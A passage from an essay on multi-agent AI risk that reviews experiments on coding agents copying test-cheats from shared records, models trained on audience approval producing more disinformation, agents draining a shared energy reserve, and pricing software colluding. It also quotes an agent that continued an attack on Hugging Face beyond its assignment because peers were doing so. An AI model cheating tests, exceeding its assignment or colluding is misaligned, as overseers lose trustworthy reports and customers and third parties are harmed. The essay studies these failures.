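Most agents cheated even when the record presented an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84, compared with all 84 when it presented the same code as a colleague's). A good deal of this imitation could therefore happen with an agent working alone with a bad example in its files. A shared record makes the problem worse because it can put the same example in front of every agent.

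Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents behaved honestly. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

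On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. This also makes the comparison between neighbours harder to interpret. If many agents cheat on a problem, more of them will have cheating neighbours even if no agent copies another. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of imitation.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid suggests running hidden tests before accepting any code, which would keep many bad examples from gaining approval.

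The agents didn't seem to develop a lasting tendency to cheat. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

The choice of model mattered here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

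Similar reasoning appeared in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent learned a method from its peers and also used their behaviour to justify continuing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this agent, which recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

### Training to win over an audience

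Vaid didn't retrain the agents' underlying models, so a new agent mostly started without the habit. Training can make such changes last. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions of a message. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the more popular version. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what members of the audience thought of both versions. The table gives the share of messages with each kind of problem before and after training with this variant.

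| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

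Most of the rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave the number of dead as 80, when the figure in the news report was at least 78.

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. That rise is serious, though most posts still contained none. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average, but the average rise in campaign disinformation disappeared and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

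After training, Qwen's sales pitches were more misleading but hardly more popular. Llama's pitches gained popularity, and the gain held with real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The cause here is training that rewards popularity, and how much competition contributes is less clear. Both versions of each training message came from the same model, so a monopoly that trained its AI on customers' approval might get the same result. Christiano's fraudulent financial AI is a similar case. Competition may explain why a firm would use such training and find it hard to stop. Researchers could test the effect of competition by training the models of several rival firms against one another and measuring whether deception increases with the number of rivals.

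### Draining a shared reserve

Agents can harm one another without copying or even communicating. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four agents in charge of separate electricity supplies that drew on one shared energy reserve. They told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce what was available later, but they didn't ask the agents to protect it.

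The reserve refilled itself each day, like a stock of fish:

Energy added = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets how quickly it refills. The capacity was 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and the reserve started half full. In a condition with r at 0.611, the reserve gained the most when half full, about 9.2 kWh a day. It gained only 6.9 kWh a day when it held 15 kWh, and 2.8 kWh a day when it held 5 kWh.

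After using their own batteries, the four agents together still needed 11 kWh a night. If they took all of it from the reserve, the reserve would shrink and then refill more slowly. To keep it level, they had to cut their combined use by about 1.8 kWh a night, which is less than half a kWh of each agent's 10 kWh demand. Agents could switch off some of their demand, and the researchers calculated that a sustainable plan was possible.

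The groups didn't find one. Each group had four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. In 29 of 30 runs, the reserve was effectively empty at some point within 24 rounds. An empty reserve doesn't refill by itself, so the nightly shortage rises from 1.8 kWh to the full 11. When the reserve could refill fast enough to meet demand, the same models almost always kept it at a healthy level, so they weren't just taking as much as possible.

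Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four self-interested planners would preserve the reserve if each valued the next round's service at 95 per cent of the current round's, but would drain it at 90 per cent. The AI groups behaved like the less patient planners, though the experiment doesn't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate.

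More reasoning helped only Gemini. The reserve refills fastest at a certain level, and Gemini's average shortfall below that level fell from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT and Grok did not improve.

The result of this experiment comes from sharing a resource, and it is closer than the others to Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process. Models from three companies all drained the reserve, although none had that as a goal. But the agents couldn't talk, see one another's withdrawals or agree on rules, as real communities often do to protect fisheries and pastures. The researchers also didn't refill the reserve partway through a run. If they had, and the agents had drained it again, the group would fit Flint's definition of an optimising system much better.

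### Whether the agents were aligned to begin with

Someone who agrees with Christiano can reply that none of these studies started with fully aligned agents. Opus 4.1 sometimes wrote harmful plans on its own, and much of the gap closed when a newer model replaced it. Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, while Opus 5.5 obeyed it in the same situation. El and Zou changed their models through training, so the models that deceived people weren't the original ones. The agents that drained the reserve failed at the task their users had given them, which may have been incompetence rather than misalignment.

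This is a good objection to the claim that aligned agents become dangerous in groups. It is a weaker objection to Critch's argument, which is mainly about nearly aligned agents. Someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have found a fault in 7 per cent of cases, and could easily have missed that one accepted example would make the fault almost universal. Even if defects in individual agents are the underlying cause, tests on single agents can badly underestimate the effects of those defects.

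The objection also becomes circular if people call an agent misaligned whenever its group does harm. Groups of aligned agents would then be harmless by definition, and no experiment could distinguish Christiano's view from Critch's. Großmann argues that researchers should set the standard for alignment beforehand, much as a court judging negligence asks what someone could have known at the time. He also thinks aligned agents can form harmful groups. The drivers and their faithful navigators in Braess's road network show that this is possible in principle, but not how often it happens with real AI systems.

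### What a decisive experiment would need

In a decisive experiment, researchers would first write down what each agent's user wants and which harms to other people count as failures. They would then test the same agents in four situations, keeping the model, tools and total computing time constant.

| What the agent receives | What harm that first appears here would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The whole task, alone | The agent is unsafe by itself |
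| Its part of the task, alone | Splitting up the task hides the danger |
| Its part, with recorded messages from a group | The agent follows bad examples or gives in to pressure |
| Its part, in a live group | The agents' responses to one another create the harm |

Shen and colleagues compared whole tasks with live groups, so their figures can't separate the last three explanations. They could test the bank's request by asking a lone agent to project revenue from poor borrowers without telling it about the rest of the plan. If it complied as readily as it had in the consultancy, the missing information would probably explain its behaviour there.

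The tests on single agents would have to be very large. Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases, but its true cheating rate could still be about 3.5 per cent. At that rate, a network of 256 agents would produce about nine cheats a round, which might be enough to start an outbreak among agents that copy one another. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 trials with no cheating.

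The group tests should run for a long time without a planted cheat, and include agents from several companies. They should also cover different kinds of relationship between agents. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between groups with a common aim, groups whose members have partly conflicting aims, and contests that one member can win only if another loses. We can't learn how agents would behave if they worked for rival banks by testing them in a consultancy where they share a client.

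Finally, researchers would compare remedies by giving some groups agents with better individual training, others new rules (such as letting any agent stop the work), and others both. If better-trained agents did no harm even under the old rules, that would support Christiano's view. If agents that had passed every test individually still did harm together until the rules changed, that would support Critch's view with an example that these studies don't yet provide.

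## Firms and automated markets as real examples

Companies and automated markets have been running for much longer than any experiment with AI agents, and with real money. Some writers think they already include paperclip maximisers. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says technology companies behave similarly, trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. The strawberry AI never evaluates whether its plan is good, and he thinks companies don't either. He grants that the people who run companies could do this, but says capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

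Punya Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) describes the novelist Charles Stross's view of corporations as AIs that have escaped their creators' control. On this view, expecting a company to act ethically may be like expecting a paperclip maximiser to stop before it uses up the planet.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander accepts about half of Chiang's argument. He agrees that capitalism pushes relentlessly towards money, as evolution does towards offspring and politics towards votes. Facebook's staff all know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander rejects Chiang's conclusion that fear of AI is fear of capitalism in disguise. He compares it to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because stars resemble one. Some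 of his readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism. One added that the two worries overlap, because the companies most likely to build very powerful AI care mostly about money.

The likeness has limits. A company needs workers, customers and lenders, and any of them can leave. It also needs courts to enforce its contracts, and those courts can fine it or break it up. Nor is it more capable than the society around it. A bank can't make a million copies of its best employee, and although it may outwit any one of its customers, regulators, newspapers and rival banks also employ clever people.

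These restraints don't always work, as tobacco companies showed by selling a lethal product for decades. Companies are good evidence that an organisation can push steadily towards a result that many of its members dislike. They are much weaker evidence that it would continue until everyone was dead, because a company can't survive without workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove that dependence.

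### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two main market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed what happened. The CFTC's page for the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists their findings, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

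Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that tried to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

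Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and avoid holding much at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41, sold about 2,000 of them. They were competing with the fund's program for buyers, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

All this trading made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800. If computers then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no more people want to own the contracts. Something like this happened at 2:45. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped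 another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but can't complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared, and the price soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices recovered, so its sales can't have caused the crash without the other traders' reactions.

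Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from earlier ones.

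Nobody seems to have wanted the crash. The report doesn't name the fund, but Waddell & Reed, which many people blamed, said it hadn't intentionally disrupted the markets. The program followed its instructions and probably served its owner badly, since it sold about 35,000 contracts before the price stopped falling. The same fund had earlier sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. A better program might have prevented the crash, which supports Christiano's emphasis on individual systems. But the programs at the firms that stopped trading worked as designed, and together they made the crash worse.

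The crash isn't a good example of an optimiser in Flint's sense, because the market didn't return to its low point after the pause. The crash was also easy to correct, because the exchange could stop every E-Mini trader at once. No such authority exists in Critch's fictional flash war. The regulators soon added a rule that pauses trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10 per cent in the previous five.

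### How pricing software learns to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods would earn more if both charged high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. They can keep prices high if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the shops never agree to it.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover it for themselves. Two programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market, round after round. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the round before. That gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a next price. For each combination, the program kept an estimate of the profit it would earn from then on, and corrected the estimate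 whenever it tried that combination:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, usually 0.95, is the weight it gives to profit one round later. This method is called Q-learning. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to choosing whichever price had the highest estimate. They started with no information about the market and couldn't send messages.

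Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms obtained:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination of learning speed and experimentation tested, and 85 per cent in the version studied most closely.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for one round and observed how the other responded. The table applies their demand model to a typical case, with 100 potential customers and goods that cost $1 each to make.

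| | Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A's profit in the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep the high price | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.30 |
| A undercuts B | $1.62 | $1.78 | $35.50 |
| B retaliates, and A expects it | $1.54 | $1.54 | $25.00 |

When Firm A cuts its price, it gains $3.20 in that round but loses $7.30 in the next, with smaller losses while prices climb back over the next few rounds. Such cuts were unprofitable in over 95 per cent of cases. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory, and so couldn't punish price cuts, and nearly all of it disappeared when they gave little weight to future profit. The programs had therefore learned to collude without being told to.

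A pair of trained pricing programs fits Flint's definition better than the flash crash does. In 92 per cent of sessions, the programs would have returned to their usual high prices from any of the 225 possible situations. When the researchers paired programs that had not trained together, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, but it recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

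The main reason for doubt is that the programs learn slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. If firms changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, though prices start to rise well before then. The simulated market is also much simpler and steadier than most real ones.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in Germany, where AI pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Because stations don't announce that they use it, the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them from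 the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's choice from how many stations of the same brand had adopted the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a shorter article with the same title that adoption raised margins (the difference between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays for it) by about 15 per cent.

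Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software, so it wasn't simply better at judging what drivers would pay. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, that rise would add about €1.60 to the price of 50 litres. Once all the stations in an area had adopted the software, they were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise.

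This looks a lot like the punishment in the simulations, but it isn't proof of it. The researchers had to guess which stations used the software, and say there is no direct evidence that any company broke the law. Many stations may also have bought the same product, since Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from a2i Systems. A shared supplier could coordinate prices more directly than programs that learn separately.

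### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need years of practice in a particular market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Every round, each model received its recent sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices and its notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. Each run lasted 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours at five minutes a round.

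The models charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions tested. One set repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky options and reminded it that the cheaper seller usually sells more. The first led to substantially higher prices, and to profits close to a monopoly's. A shop owner could easily choose either wording without suspecting that it would affect competition.

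Fish and colleagues also rewound the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged more, by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. The notes therefore affected the models' prices, and avoiding a price war was one reason those prices were high.

The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning study. If one seller charged a dollar less, the other's next price was about 10 cents lower under the first instructions and only 2 cents lower under the second. Some of the high prices in the second case may come from poor experimentation. But the effect doesn't seem to disappear in more capable models, since the same pattern appears with GPT-5.2 in the August 2026 version of the paper. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which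 models that could communicate did so to collude.

Software that shops on people's behalf may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The shoppers lost out even though the companies had no agreement with each other.

### What the law can reach

Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between rivals. As Clark and Ershov point out, a company that independently adopts pricing software doesn't break the law in most countries, even if its prices rise. The law is lenient partly because people find tacit collusion hard to sustain, especially in markets with more than two or three sellers. Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that software may sustain it better than people do.

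Automated pricing should be easier to challenge in court when rivals use the same supplier than when their programs learn separately, like those in the experiments. American tenants brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas hotels, and held that selling the same pricing software to competing hotels didn't in itself restrain trade.

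Some economists want authorities to ban particular pricing rules, such as automatic retaliation against price cuts. Investigators can test for such rules by putting a company's software in a simulated market and seeing how it responds to a cheaper rival, whereas they can't rerun a manager's decisions. Such tests are harder with language models because no line of code contains the rule and a small change in the instructions can alter the result. Asking the model doesn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no, which an honest merchant might reasonably believe.

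Officials have begun to reject ignorance as an excuse. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He expects companies to understand how their pricing technology works. This expectation may encourage them to test it, but a company that found its software was earning extra profit lawfully would have little reason to change it.

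### Why the owners don't lose

| Case | What it optimised | Did anyone want the result? | Did each part serve its owner? | Who lost | Did anything resist correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco companies | Profit | Owners wanted the sales, not the deaths | Mostly | Smokers | Yes, through lobbying |
| Flash crash | Selling speed and many firms' trading profits | No | Not always | Investors who sold at the bottom | No, a short pause was enough |
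| German petrol stations | Each station's profit | Owners wanted higher margins | Apparently | Drivers | Possibly, by matching price cuts |
| Simulated sellers | Each seller's long-run profit | Their users asked only for profit | Yes | Nobody, but real customers would pay more | Yes, by punishing price cuts |

The pricing programs resist a competitor's price cut, but nothing suggests that they would resist their owners. A petrol station can switch off its software at any time, and keeps it on because the software makes money.

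In Critch's production web, firms also work well together at other people's expense, but there the owners die too. In the pricing cases, the extra money goes to the owners. In the example above, when both firms charge $1.78 instead of the competitive price of about $1.47, they gain about $20 a round between them and their customers lose about $27.50. Software can therefore serve every owner faithfully and still make the world as a whole poorer. This is a problem for the view that one-to-one alignment protects people who don't own the AI. It doesn't answer Christiano, who asked why an AI that served its owners would let them lose everything.

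Owners could lose a little overall if such pricing spread everywhere. If the same people owned all the firms in an economy, in equal shares, and bought all the goods, they would gain $20 as owners and lose $27.50 as customers in every market like this one. Yet a firm that gave up its software while others kept theirs would probably earn less, so the owners would need a law or a joint decision to end the pricing. Real ownership is far less equal, so many large shareholders would still gain more than they lost.

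This process also has a limit. If prices in the example rose above about $1.92, the two firms would lose so many customers that their profits would fall. Software that maximises profit has a reason to stop there, as long as its owner makes money by selling to people.
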